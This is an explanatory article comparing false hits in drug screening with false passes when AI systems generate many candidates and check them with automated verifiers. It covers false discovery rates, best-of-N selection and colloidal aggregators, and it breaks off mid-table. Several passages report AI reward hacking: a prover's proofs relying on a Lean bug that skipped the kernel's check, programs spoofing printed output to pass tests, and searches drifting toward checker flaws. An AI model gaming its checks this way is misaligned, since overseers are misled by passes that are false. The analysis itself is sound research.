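# False discoveries when AI agents generate many candidates and check them with automated verifiers

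## What is a false discovery in a system that generates and checks?

A false discovery is a wrong answer that has passed a test meant to reject wrong answers. False discoveries occur wherever people produce many possible answers, test them all cheaply and keep the ones that pass. Drug companies have for decades tested large collections of chemicals this way, hoping that a few will act on a disease. AI systems can similarly generate hundreds of computer programs, mathematical proofs, molecules or scientific hypotheses to be tested. In both cases some of what passes is wrong, and finding out how much takes slower, more expensive work.

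The same terms can describe both. A *generator* (a chemical library, a language model, a team of AI agents) supplies *candidates*, each a single proposed answer. A *checker*, which AI researchers usually call a verifier, accepts, rejects or ranks them. A *hit* is a candidate that the first checker accepts. The *ground truth* is whether the hit does what people wanted, and people use checkers only because ground truth is hard to establish. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) describes the AI version as a loop in which the generator can repeatedly query an easy-to-run verifier, while the "oracle" that gives the right answer is harder to run and generally unavailable during the run.

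### A drug screen and a program search

Smiejkowska, Oorts and colleagues (2024), in *A high-throughput target-based screening approach*, looked for chemicals that block mycothione reductase, an enzyme that helps the tuberculosis bacterium withstand chemical attack. They tested 137,585 compounds on plates with 384 small wells. A second set of reagents turns the working enzyme's by-product into light, so a dim well suggests a blocked enzyme. A compound counted as a hit if it cut activity by at least 25% and stood out clearly from the plate's normal scatter. They found 1,042 hits, or 0.76% of the library, an ordinary rate for such screens.

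The team then retested the hits over a range of concentrations, and 66% kept their activity. Another test left the enzyme out and supplied the by-product directly, to expose compounds that merely interfered with the light. The team also tested the compounds for purity and for activity against related enzymes. The campaign ended with 19 compounds, but nine of those were chemical relatives that the team had added late on from other collections, so only ten of the original 1,042 hits survived. Not all the rejected hits were false, since some blocked the enzyme but were impure or blocked related enzymes as well. The checks also fell some way short of establishing ground truth, because the compounds that worked against bacteria inside host cells also harmed the cells at similar concentrations.

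In the AI case, a language model receives a programming task, writes a program, runs it against some tests and tries again until something passes. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) scaled this to 500 programs per task, using a small model, AI-written tests and a method called CodeT that picks one program based on the test results. On BigCodeBench, a standard set of coding tasks, at least one of the 500 programs was correct for about 80% of the tasks, but CodeT picked a correct one for 54.7%. Even the best possible use of the same test results would have reached only 61.7%, because correct and incorrect programs often behaved identically on the tests. On LiveCodeBench, a harder set, none of the 500 programs was correct for 57% of the tasks, so any program that passed the tests for those tasks was a false discovery.

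### Two error rates

The *false pass rate* is the share of wrong candidates that a checker accepts. It describes the checker, but someone using the accepted candidates needs to know what share of them are wrong. That share is the *false discovery proportion*, and its expected value is the *false discovery rate* (FDR). The false discovery proportion can be very different from the false pass rate.

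Suppose a generator produces 10,000 candidates and 1% of them, 100, are right. The checker accepts 90% of right candidates and 2% of wrong ones. It therefore accepts 90 right candidates and 198 of the 9,900 wrong ones, and 69% of the hits are false. By ordinary standards this is a good checker, with a correct verdict on about 98% of everything it sees. The trouble is that wrong candidates outnumber right ones 99 to 1, so a small fraction of the wrong ones is still a bigger pile than nearly all of the right ones. With the same checker and a better generator, the list looks completely different:

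| Right candidates among 10,000 | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Share of hits that are false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 (20%) | 1,800 | 160 | 8% |
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 198 | 69% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 9 | 200 | 96% |

If π is the share of candidates that are right (the *base rate*), *a* the share of right candidates accepted and *f* the false pass rate, the expected share of false hits is about *f*(1 − π) / [*f*(1 − π) + *a*π]. To get the 1% list down to 8% false, the checker's false pass rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.08%. Right answers are rare in most chemical libraries, which largely explains why "false positives often dominate initial hit lists" (*Inhibitors of the integrase–transportin-SR2 interaction block HIV nuclear import*).

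The base rate can also fall while a system is running. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) models an AI system that generates candidates, keeps those the verifier accepts and retrains on them. As the system uses up the easy finds, new right answers become rarer, so a false pass rate that did little harm at first can eventually lead the verifier to accept wrong answers faster than right ones.

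Some papers confuse the false positive rate with the false discovery proportion. *Structural Verification for Reliable EDA Code Generation without Tool-in-the-Loop Debugging* (2026), for example, reports a "false positive rate" of 20.0% and a precision of 80.0%. Precision is the share of accepted programs that work, so the 20% is a false discovery proportion, and it would change if the generator got better or worse.

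Checkers also reject right answers. In *Veritas* (2026), AI-written checkers for 33 computer tasks rejected 97% of attempts that did nothing, but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. The official tests for the same tasks mostly err by accepting wrong answers. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) lists 28 defects in one suite's checkers, of which 24 caused correct work to be rejected and two let incorrect work through. Those two may still matter more, because a wrongly accepted program ends the search with a wrong answer, while a wrongly rejected one loses some credit and the generator can try again.

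### Noise, blind spots and flaws that a search finds

Random noise is the simplest cause of a false pass. *Novel inhibitors that target bacterial virulence identified via HTS* describes a screen of 1.65 million compounds from the drug company GSK, for any that stop *Shigella* bacteria surviving inside immune cells. The first run gave 23,118 hits. The team put 20,721 of them through two more runs, and 1,482, about 7%, were active all three times. Measurements wobble, and with 1.65 million of them a great many inactive compounds will land on the wrong side of the cutoff once. (The repeat runs also served to weed out compounds toxic to the host cells, so noise may not explain every loss.)

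A blind spot is different, because the candidate passes every time. *Discovery of a non-nucleoside inhibitor that binds to a novel site* reports a pilot screen of about 11,000 compounds against an enzyme from a respiratory virus. The hit rate was above 3.6%, which the team found suspicious. Their test also relied on a chain of further enzymes to turn a by-product into light. When they left out the viral enzyme and added the by-product by hand, about 80% of the hits were still active, which showed that those compounds were blocking the signal system. Repeating the original test would not have removed them, because they really did dim the light. Hu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *A Collection of Useful Nuisance Compounds (CONS) for Interrogation of Bioassay Integrity*, observe that screening naturally concentrates such compounds.

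Software tests can also miss errors. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) shows a program that passed every test in a benchmark's suite but gave a wrong answer on another valid input. The tests didn't cover that input, and nobody had set out to exploit the gap.

The compounds in a chemical library exist before the test and stay the same whatever it shows. An AI generator, by contrast, often sees which of its candidates passed and produces more like them. If a flaw in the checker is easier to reach than a real solution, this feedback leads the search to the flaw. Exploiting the checker in this way is usually called reward hacking in AI work, and it requires no intent. It also makes the false pass rate unstable. Hegazy and colleagues point out that a verifier that is reliable on isolated queries can accumulate false acceptances once a generator adapts to it.

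*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a case from Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. In versions before 4.20.0, a bug let one command report success even though Lean's core program, the kernel, had never checked the result. At least three "proofs" claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning, depended on this bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that such provers "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". Three proofs are weak evidence for a claim about "any" loophole, and they don't show whether training led the model to the bug or the model found it by chance. In either case, training that rewards accepted proofs would reinforce use of the bug.

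The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Repeating the same test removes noise. A blind spot needs a test with different weaknesses, and a flaw that a search has found may need to be fixed before the search continues.

### What each kind of checker leaves unchecked

**Unit tests** run a program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones, so every other input goes unchecked. They can also rely on the wrong evidence, as when one checker in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* graded a number that the candidate reported about its own work instead of recomputing it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) fed deliberately wrong answers to checkers with known bugs. The buggy unit tests passed 56% of them, including programs that spoofed the printed output, and a buggy math checker passed 83%, often because the right number appeared somewhere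 before the final answer. Strict versions passed none. These results show how badly a checker can fail, but they are weak evidence of how typical checkers perform.

**Simulators** can't test for effects that their model of the world omits, and some cases are too big for them to run. For example, ordinary computers can evaluate quantum algorithms only on small or restricted instances. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Kohli et al., 2026), teams of AI agents avoided this limit by proving in Lean that their quantum programs were correct.

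**Scoring functions** reduce a candidate to a number, such as an estimate of how well a molecule fits a protein in a computed pose. *Integrated Screening Cascades for Ion-Channel Drug Discovery* calls such a pose "a hypothesis rather than proof of mechanism". Sometimes the ground truth is also a score. In the protein-design experiments of Hegazy and colleagues, the checker is the structure predictor ESMFold, and the "oracle" is AlphaFold 3, a better predictor that needs more compute. A design counts as right when AlphaFold 3's prediction agrees, before anyone has made the protein.

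**AI judges** are language models that examine a candidate and give a verdict. They can catch problems that are hard to write a test for. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark that accepts a formula if it matches a known value to high precision, and uses an AI judge to reject formulas that simply have the answer written in. The judge's own verdict can be wrong, however, and its reliability largely depends on how the judge checks. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarizes an experiment in which AI agents wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. The agents were reliable checkers when they ran the code, but many scientific claims can't be checked that way.

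**Proof checkers** are the strictest of these verifiers. Adamczewski and Bloom use one called Comparator, which requires the submitted theorem to be identical to a trusted copy, permits only Lean's standard axioms and replays the whole proof through the kernel. Users must still trust the kernel, Comparator and its sandbox. The formal statement also may not say what mathematicians meant, in which case a valid proof may not establish the intended result. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automated tools over five widely used Lean benchmarks and their variants, and got 4,833 warnings. Many are probably harmless, and some repeat across versions of the same benchmark, but 398 came with machine-checkable evidence of a defect. Some statements had contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved. Others were defective because Lean defines both 2 − 3 and 2 / 0 as 0 for natural numbers.

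### How widely AI systems work this way

No one has measured how common the method is, but specialists treat it as normal. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) say that when a verifier is available, it is standard to sample many outputs in parallel and keep the best. Avestimehr and colleagues see the version with retraining as the emerging "dominant paradigm for AI-driven knowledge discovery". According to *AgentDiscover* (2026), a family of systems that evolve programs against an automatic evaluator descends from FunSearch, published in 2024.

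An 18-year-old student built Left to Solve, a website where anyone can point an AI agent at a list of tens of thousands of open math problems. The site uses a Lean checker to accept or reject proofs. An early count on the site showed 368 accepted proofs, mostly of known results, and no open problem solved. Within days, IBTimes UK's *Teenager Builds AI Maths Platform Between Classes* (2026) reported 2,616 solutions. Richard DeMillo, who collects cases of what he considers verification hype on his blog, replied in Number 10's *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026) that thousands of the accepted items still needed adjudication and that many (he gives no figure) had already been classified as addressing the wrong question.

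Under more controlled conditions, success on open problems ranges from rare to fairly common. Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran an agent on 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and resolved nine. The agent also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences. In a later benchmark, announced in *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, the best model resolved 147 of the same 492. Adamczewski and Bloom picked 68 Erdős problems for difficulty and interest. The best of five models scored 3% on these, and the others scored zero. They also complain that most announcements of AI successes in mathematics don't disclose how many problems the AI attempted, which is needed to estimate a base rate.

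The agent solved nine of 353 problems, a base rate of 2.5%. If Chaudhuri and colleagues had relied on a checker that passed 2% of wrong answers, they could have expected about seven false solutions alongside the nine real ones, even if the agent submitted only one answer per problem.

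## Does generating more candidates make the results less reliable?

In the simplest case it doesn't. Suppose the candidates are independent of one another, the checker passes or fails each one separately, and its user keeps everything that passes. As before, a share π of the candidates is right, and the checker accepts a share *a* of the right ones and a share *f* of the wrong ones. From N candidates it will accept, on average, N*a*π right ones and N*f*(1 − π) wrong ones, so the false share of the hits is

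N*f*(1 − π) / [N*f*(1 − π) + N*a*π] = *f*(1 − π) / [*f*(1 − π) + *a*π].

The N cancels. Each hit has this same chance of being false whether it came from a batch of ten or ten million. What grows is the number of false hits, and with it the chance of having at least one. A single candidate turns into a false hit with probability *f*(1 − π), so the chance of at least one among N candidates is 1 − [1 − *f*(1 − π)]^N. For the checker used as an example earlier, which accepts 90% of right candidates and 2% of wrong ones when 1% are right, the numbers are:

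| Candidates | Expected right hits | Expected false hits | Chance of at least one false hit | False share of hits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 18% | 69% |
| 100 | 0.9 | 2 | 86% | 69% |
| 10,000 | 90 | 198 | nearly 100% | 69% |

A chemist who will retest every hit should care most about the share of hits that are false, because it determines how much of the retesting is wasted. The chance of at least one false hit matters more when someone announces a single success. Even if a problem has no solution, 100 attempts against a checker with a 2% false pass rate have an 87% chance of producing something that passes. This is one reason to ask how many attempts a team made.

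Many AI systems return one answer instead of a list. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows that when the system picks at random among the candidates that passed, its chance of returning a right answer is the chance that anything passes multiplied by the share of passes that are right. With the checker above, 10 attempts yield a right answer 8% of the time, a wrong one 17% of the time, and no answer the rest of the time. With 100 attempts, the system is right 30% of the time and wrong 65% of the time. More attempts make the system answer more often but don't change the chance that a given answer is right, so its success rate can never exceed 31%.

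### Stopping at the first pass

That calculation used the same π for every problem. In practice, some problems are much harder than others. In Iyengar's example from MATH, a set of competition problems, the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves the average problem 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

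This matters for a system that keeps trying until something passes. Imagine that half the problems are easy, with half of all attempts right, and half are impossible for this generator. The checker accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones. With one attempt per problem, about 6% of the answers that pass are false. If the system may try up to 10 times, the figure is 17%, and with up to 100 tries it is 47%. The generator and the checker haven't changed. The easy problems get their right answers almost at once and drop out, and after that every new pass comes from a problem on which only wrong answers can pass. (If the system instead made the same number of attempts on every problem and pooled all the passes, the false share would stay at 6%, though the hits on the impossible problems would all be false.)

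Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on real programs. They used the unit tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks, as the checker. They then judged correctness with HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests. They drew at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task from each model. The models included GPT-4o and members of the Llama 3.1, Code Llama and Cohere Command families.

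Programs from weaker models were more likely to be wrong even after passing the original tests, and this relationship was close to linear across model families. A model that resamples until something passes can at best be as accurate as its passing programs. If 70% of a weak model's passing programs are right, it can't match a strong model that is right 80% of the time on its first try, no matter how many times it resamples. For several of the models, this limit was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests. A manual check of ten false passes found, for example, a function that turned decimals into whole numbers, which the original tests missed because they contained only whole numbers.

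Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts are worth making when a false pass does harm. A correct program earned 1 point, a false pass lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, and finding nothing scored zero. They replayed the 200 programs for each task in 1,000 random orders, stopping each time at the first pass. With a 4-point penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. With a large enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts at all. For the imaginary generator above, the best limit with a 4-point penalty is three attempts. They trace the effect to the same cause, since the tasks split into easy ones that the models solved within a few tries and hard ones where a pass was more often false. The false share climbed steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, and they could not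 explain why.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier and are far behind current ones, so the specific numbers, such as five attempts, probably don't apply to current models. The ceiling still applies to any generator whose checker accepts some wrong answers, because it follows from arithmetic. The study also used human-written tests on simple tasks that were sometimes unclear about how to handle unusual inputs, so a few of the "wrong" programs may have followed a reasonable interpretation of the task.

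Iyengar's analysis is newer and covers 26 models, but it relies on data that others had already released, mostly from models of 2024 or earlier, including the programs that Stroebl and colleagues collected. It finds that stronger models make subtler mistakes. On HumanEval, the tests accepted only 1.5% of the wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is compatible with the result from Stroebl and colleagues, who measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass. If a strong model is wrong 10% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, about 3% of its passing programs are wrong. If a weak model is wrong 90% of the time and only 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, the share is about 12%. A better generator can therefore have fewer wrong programs among those that pass, even though each of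 its mistakes is harder to catch. Iyengar's finding also means that a false pass rate measured with one generator may not hold for the next.

### Choosing the highest score

Many checkers give each candidate a score, and the system returns the one with the highest score, a method called *best-of-N*. Here the number of candidates does affect reliability, because the winning score tends to rise with N. The effect depends on whether the candidates with the very highest scores are actually correct.

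Suppose a fifth of the candidates are right. The checker gives a high score to 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones, and a low score to nearly everything else. But one wrong candidate in 1,000 triggers a bug and gets a perfect score, which no right candidate ever reaches. The chance that the winner is wrong is then:

| Candidates scored | Chance that the top scorer is wrong |
| --- | --- |
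| 1 | 80% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 69% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% |

With ten candidates, the bug hardly ever appears, and choosing the highest score helps a great deal. With 10,000, it almost certainly appears, and the system selects a candidate that triggered it. If the system had instead accepted every candidate with a high or perfect score, 31% of those accepted would have been false at every N, because a pass/fail rule gives a candidate that triggers the bug no more weight than any other that passes.

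In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked out the general theory by comparing best-of-N with *rejection sampling*, in which the system sets a minimum score in advance and returns the first candidate that reaches it. They describe the checker by its ROC curve, which plots, for every possible minimum score, the share of right candidates accepted (*a*) against the share of wrong ones accepted (*f*). At each minimum score, the false share follows the formula at the start of this section, so the checker affects it only through the ratio of *a* to *f*. Raising the minimum score lowers the false share as long as it removes a larger proportion of the accepted wrong candidates than of the accepted right ones. It also requires more attempts, since the system needs on average 1 / [*a*π + *f*(1 − π)] candidates to get one that passes.

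They prove that both methods approach the same accuracy as computation grows, and that the ratio of *a* to *f* at the strictest thresholds determines this accuracy. If the ROC curve is concave, meaning that the ratio never gets worse as the threshold rises, then drawing more candidates can't make best-of-N less accurate. The curve in the example above is not concave, because the strictest threshold accepts only buggy candidates. With a concave curve, rejection sampling is also at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of candidates. In practice, though, best-of-N uses an amount of computation that is known beforehand, and it can run all its attempts at once.

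Another theorem shows that results from small N put almost no limits on what happens at large N. For any record of best-of-N results up to some number of candidates (short of a checker that ends up perfect), some scoring functions fit the record as closely as one likes but end up always wrong as N grows, while others fit it equally closely and end up always right. Experiments with Qwen3 and Llama models on school-level math problems showed a milder version of this. On one question, different checkers gave nearly identical best-of-N results up to three candidates and then diverged. On the full GSM8K set, a small and a large Qwen3 model did equally well as checkers at first and differed only with more candidates. Iyengar had the same difficulty forecasting best-of-N results for software agents. Changing the assumption about the highest scores turned a forecast 5 points too high into one 7 points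 too low.

Two other papers study what happens when quality is a matter of degree. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-N to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item most. The more candidates compete, the more likely it is that the winner was chosen because its quality was overestimated. Their abstract calls the resulting rise and fall in true quality "inevitable", but their theorem shows only that true quality changes direction at most once as N grows, so it could also keep rising, keep falling, or fall and then rise.

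In one of their experiments, small scoring models learned from a larger model's preferences and then ranked 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, as the number of candidates grew, the larger model's score for the top-ranked response rose and then fell. The experiment treats that score as the true quality, although it is itself a model's judgment. Since quality has at most one peak, a user can look for the number of candidates at which it occurs and generate no more than that. Their method for finding the peak, HedgeTune, needs a sample of candidates with both the scoring model's scores and true ones.

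Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, put a bound on how far best-of-N can fall short of a good answer. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

*C*/N + √(N*ε*²),

where *C* is larger when the generator rarely produces good answers, and *ε*² is the checker's average squared error on the generator's ordinary output. The first term shrinks as N grows, because more attempts make a good candidate more likely. The second grows, because *ε* is an average and can hide rare but serious errors. A checker that is perfect except for an error of 1 on one response in 1,000 has an *ε*² of 0.001. At N = 1,000 the second term has reached 1, the full size of that error, and by then best-of-N has probably drawn the bad response and may well choose it.

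This is an upper bound, so results need not get worse, but Huang and colleagues also construct problems on which best-of-N does lose that much. With one public reward model on GSM8K, they saw accuracy rise with N and then fall. Their alternative to best-of-N accepts a candidate with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a cutoff. A candidate with an extremely high score then has a good chance of being selected but no guarantee, and with a suitable setting, the expected quality has a lower bound that holds however large N becomes. Chemists who rank very large libraries of molecules by a computed docking score have met the same problem, with artifacts collecting at the top of the list.

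### Discarding unfinished answers

Some systems use the checker before an answer is complete. Yu, Li and Wang (2025) tested one such system in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*. A model writes several possible first steps of a solution, a scoring model ranks them, and the system keeps the best few and extends each in several ways. It repeats the ranking and extending until the solutions are finished. The researchers compared this method with plain sampling, in which the model writes the same number of complete solutions, and counted the problems for which each method produced at least one correct solution.

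Guided search was much better when each method finished only one solution, and worse when each finished many. With a checker that scored individual steps on GSM8K, it led by more than 20 points with one solution, was behind once each method finished 16, and trailed by about 5 points at 32. The reversal was worst on the hardest level of MATH, where guided search with another checker went from 7 points ahead with one solution to 24 points behind with 32. Yu and colleagues traced that checker's failed searches and found that between 77% and 89% had contained a promising partial solution that the checker ranked too low to keep. The generators were small 7-billion-parameter models, so the numbers of solutions at which guided search fell behind are probably out of date.

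The experiment measured lost right answers but did not count false hits. The two are connected because a search that discards right answers leaves a lower π for the final check. Step-by-step checking also creates more opportunities for errors to affect the result. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that "seemingly benign errors" in a learned checker can build up into catastrophic failures.

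### Learning from what passed

So far we have assumed that the generator doesn't learn from the checker's verdicts. If it does, π and *f* both change during the search. Feedback reinforces every candidate that passes, right or wrong, so it can raise the share of passing candidates that are wrong when wrong answers that pass are easier to repeat than right ones. For example, a trick for passing the tests on one programming task without solving it may work on hundreds of other tasks, while a correct program usually solves only its own. Hegazy and colleagues designed their stopping guarantees for loops in which the generator learns from the checker.

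Avestimehr and colleagues' NOVA model deals with a system that keeps what passes and retrains on it. Finding the same right answer twice adds nothing new, so what counts is *m*, the chance that a candidate is both right and not yet found. If *u* is the chance that a candidate is wrong, the ratio of false to new right results in each round is about *fu* / *am*. To keep the false share of new results below a limit *L*, the false pass rate must satisfy

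*f* ≤ *amL* / [*u*(1 − *L*)].

Suppose at most 10% of accepted candidates may be wrong, the checker accepts 90% of right answers, and nearly all candidates are wrong. If 1% of candidates are new and right, the checker can accept at most about 0.1% of the wrong ones. Once the easy finds are gone and only 0.01% are new and right, it can accept at most about 0.001% of the wrong ones.

Retraining can make the problem worse. In the simplest version of the model, each round multiplies the odds of generating a retained result rather than one not yet found. If each round doubles those odds, ten rounds increase them about 1,000-fold. This happens even when the retained result is false, and some correct answers may then never be found. Avestimehr and colleagues show that pulling the generator back towards a fixed starting distribution in each round limits the distortion, but doesn't remove false results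 that the system has already kept. This work is theoretical and its model of training is very abstract, so it explains how contamination could grow but not how fast it grows in any real system.

### When more candidates improve the results

*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) reports results that seem to contradict the ceiling that Stroebl and colleagues found. A model generated many answers by random sampling, checked them itself and chose one. Scaling this up kept improving the results, and it lifted Gemini 1.5 Pro above o1-Preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, on popular benchmarks. Checking also became more accurate as the pool of answers grew. One reason may be that comparing answers helps to locate mistakes, since if two solutions disagree at some step, at least one of them is wrong there.

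The results are compatible because the checkers differ. Stroebl and colleagues used the same unit tests however many programs the models wrote, so the ceiling stayed fixed. Zhao and colleagues used more computing for checking as well as generating, and if that lowers *f* relative to *a*, the ceiling rises. The two groups also scored answers differently. A benchmark that counts only right answers treats a wrong answer like no answer, so it will reward extra attempts that wouldn't be worth making if each false pass lost 4 points.

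More checking doesn't always lower *f*. Iyengar tested this with eight AI judges, replacing a single verdict with the majority of nine verdicts from randomly chosen judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, this raised the share of questions answered correctly by 1.2 points with 4 candidates and by 4.8 points with 64. On a set of 500 MATH problems it made almost no difference. A third of the wrong answers there were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so a majority vote usually accepted them too. Extra verdicts raise the ceiling only if they increase the acceptance of right answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of wrong ones.

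Generating more candidates can also make a strict checker worthwhile. Iyengar studied a software agent whose patches an AI model graded. With one patch per issue, rejecting patches below a middling grade cut the share of issues fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter rejected some good patches and the agent had no others. The best policy was no filter with one patch, a lenient filter with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

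## How did drug screening learn that most first hits were false?

For years, chemists running large drug screens knew that many hits led nowhere, but they did not know their false pass rates. In *Screening in a spirit haunted world*, Shoichet (2006) recalls that screeners did not discuss these compounds publicly and that nobody could say what the compounds had in common. Between 2002 and 2010, Brian Shoichet's group and its collaborators found the main cause of these false hits and then traced the hits from two large screens.

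### What a screen measures

One of those screens looked for inhibitors of cruzain, an enzyme that the parasite that causes Chagas disease needs to survive. A report from the NIH Molecular Libraries Program describes the procedure. A robot puts a few microliters of enzyme solution into each of the 1,536 wells on a plate, adds a trace of one compound to each and waits 15 minutes. It then adds a short protein fragment with a dye attached. The dye glows brightly only after cruzain cuts it free, so a well brightens faster when the enzyme works faster. A camera takes four readings, 30 seconds apart. If a well brightens unusually slowly, the compound in it looks like an inhibitor.

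The chemists wanted molecules that fit into the enzyme's active site, the pocket where it cuts, and leave other proteins alone. But a compound can change the light without fitting into that site. One that glows at the same color as the dye can overwhelm the signal, and a colored one can absorb it. A compound can also block the system that produces the signal instead of the target, as most hits in the respiratory virus screen did.

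Other compounds do stop the target, but in a way that is rarely useful. Cruzain uses a reactive sulfur atom to cut proteins, and some molecules bond permanently to that atom and to similar ones in many other proteins. In *redox cycling*, a compound reacts repeatedly with a protective chemical in the solution and produces hydrogen peroxide, which can disable the enzyme.

Some first hits are false because the sample is impure or isn't the intended compound. *High-throughput screening to discover inhibitors of the CarD·RNA polymerase protein–protein interaction* describes a check on 33 fresh samples. Two had completely degraded or were the wrong compound. Most of the others were over 95% pure, but some were less than half pure, and in those the impurity may be the active substance.

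An *artifact* is a hit that passes for a reason unrelated to the desired property. From the late 1990s, most drug companies used software to flag compounds likely to cause artifacts, for instance because they were reactive or easily oxidized. Many strange hits still got past these filters.

### Molecules that clump together

Shoichet's group found the missing cause by accident while looking for inhibitors of β-lactamase, an enzyme that bacteria use to destroy penicillin and related antibiotics. Many of their hits also inhibited unrelated enzymes. *A Common Mechanism Underlying Promiscuous Inhibitors from Virtual and High-Throughput Screening* (McGovern, Caselli and colleagues, 2002) covers 15 hits from published screens and the group's own unpublished work. The hits' original targets were varied, and included a malaria enzyme, the insulin receptor, a piece of HIV's RNA and a prion. All 15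 inhibited several unrelated enzymes.

The team ruled out two obvious explanations. Diluting the mixture restored the enzymes' activity, so the compounds had not bonded permanently to them. Urea, which unfolds proteins, weakened the effect or made no difference, but it should have strengthened the effect if the compounds were also unfolding the enzymes.

The best clue was that most of the inhibition disappeared when the researchers used ten times as much β-lactamase. This is very odd for an ordinary inhibitor, because there were still about 1,000 molecules of compound for every molecule of enzyme, which should have been more than enough.

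It makes sense if the compound's molecules act in large clumps. Suppose there are 10,000 compound molecules for each enzyme molecule, but they form clumps of a million. Then there is one clump for every 100 enzyme molecules. If a clump can hold 200 enzyme molecules, the clumps capture all of the enzyme. With ten times as much enzyme, there are 1,000 enzyme molecules per clump, so 80% of the enzyme stays free.

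Light scattering and electron microscopy showed that the particles existed. They were 30 to 400 nanometers across, while the enzymes measured about 5 to 20. A well-behaved β-lactamase inhibitor formed no particles. Chemists call these clumps *colloidal aggregates*, and later experiments, which Shoichet reviews, showed how they cause false hits:

1. The molecules, many of them flat, rigid and water-repelling, clump together in water. This typically happens at micromolar concentrations, which are normal in a screen.
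2. Enzyme molecules stick to the particles. When researchers spun the mixture in a centrifuge, the enzyme came down with the particles. A fluorescent protein mixed with an aggregating compound gathered into bright spots.
3. The trapped enzyme stops working. It does not seem to unfold completely, since the fluorescent protein kept glowing. In 2006 Shoichet still regarded the reason for the inhibition as an open question. *Discovery of Polyphenolic Natural Products as SARS-CoV-2 Mpro Inhibitors for COVID-19* describes proteins as partly unfolding on the particle's surface.
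4. A little detergent breaks up the particles and frees the enzyme. Its activity returns quickly, even if the detergent goes in after the reaction has started.

An ordinary inhibitor works as a single molecule, so a little detergent should hardly affect it. Running the same test with and without detergent is therefore a cheap way to find aggregators.

McGovern and colleagues also tested 30 compounds from Pharmacia's screening library, and 20 behaved like aggregators. They had favored compounds that were repeatedly hits, so the share in the whole library was probably much lower. Even approved drugs can aggregate. Shoichet's group tested more than 50, and seven inhibited three unrelated enzymes this way, though only at about 1,000 times the concentrations at which they act on their real targets. In a screen against those enzymes at such high concentrations, these drugs would be false hits.

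### Tracing the hits to their causes

*A high-throughput screen for aggregation-based inhibition in a large compound library* (Feng et al., 2007) tested 70,563 molecules against β-lactamase, each at seven or more concentrations, to find out what share of hits aggregation could explain. Of the 1,274 inhibitors it found, 1,204 (95%) were clearly sensitive to detergent.

Babaoglu and colleagues (2008) then examined the other 70 hits in *Comprehensive mechanistic analysis of hits from high-throughput and docking screens against beta-lactamase*. Twenty-five were β-lactams, real inhibitors that bond to the enzyme but belong to the same familiar chemical family as penicillin. Another 12 were reactive compounds that bond to proteins indiscriminately. The last 33 either were aggregators after all or didn't give repeatable results, so none of the 1,274 hits was shown to be a specific, reversible inhibitor.

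The team next tried *docking*, in which a computer program estimates how well each molecule fits the active site. They used it to pick 16 molecules from the same library, which they tested at higher concentrations than before. Two were modest inhibitors, and X-ray structures showed them bound to the enzyme much as the program had predicted. The grant application for the later cruzain work, reproduced on Grantome, lists their strength as about 40 micromolar, which chemical changes improved to 8 micromolar. The first screen had therefore missed some real inhibitors as well as accepting many false ones, though inhibitors this weak are easy to miss.

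The cruzain screen was larger. In *Complementarity Between a Docking and a High-Throughput Screen*, Ferreira, Simeonov and colleagues (2010) report on 197,861 compounds, which the team tested twice at seven concentrations, once with detergent and once with almost none. They started with a loose definition of a hit, any compound that cut the enzyme's activity by more than 40% at the highest concentration. That gave 16,221 hits, about 8% of the library, which they considered too many to be believable. They sorted them as follows:

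| What the team concluded | Hits | Share of hits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aggregator | 14,243 | 87.8% |
| Not selective for cruzain, probably reactive | 745 | 4.6% |
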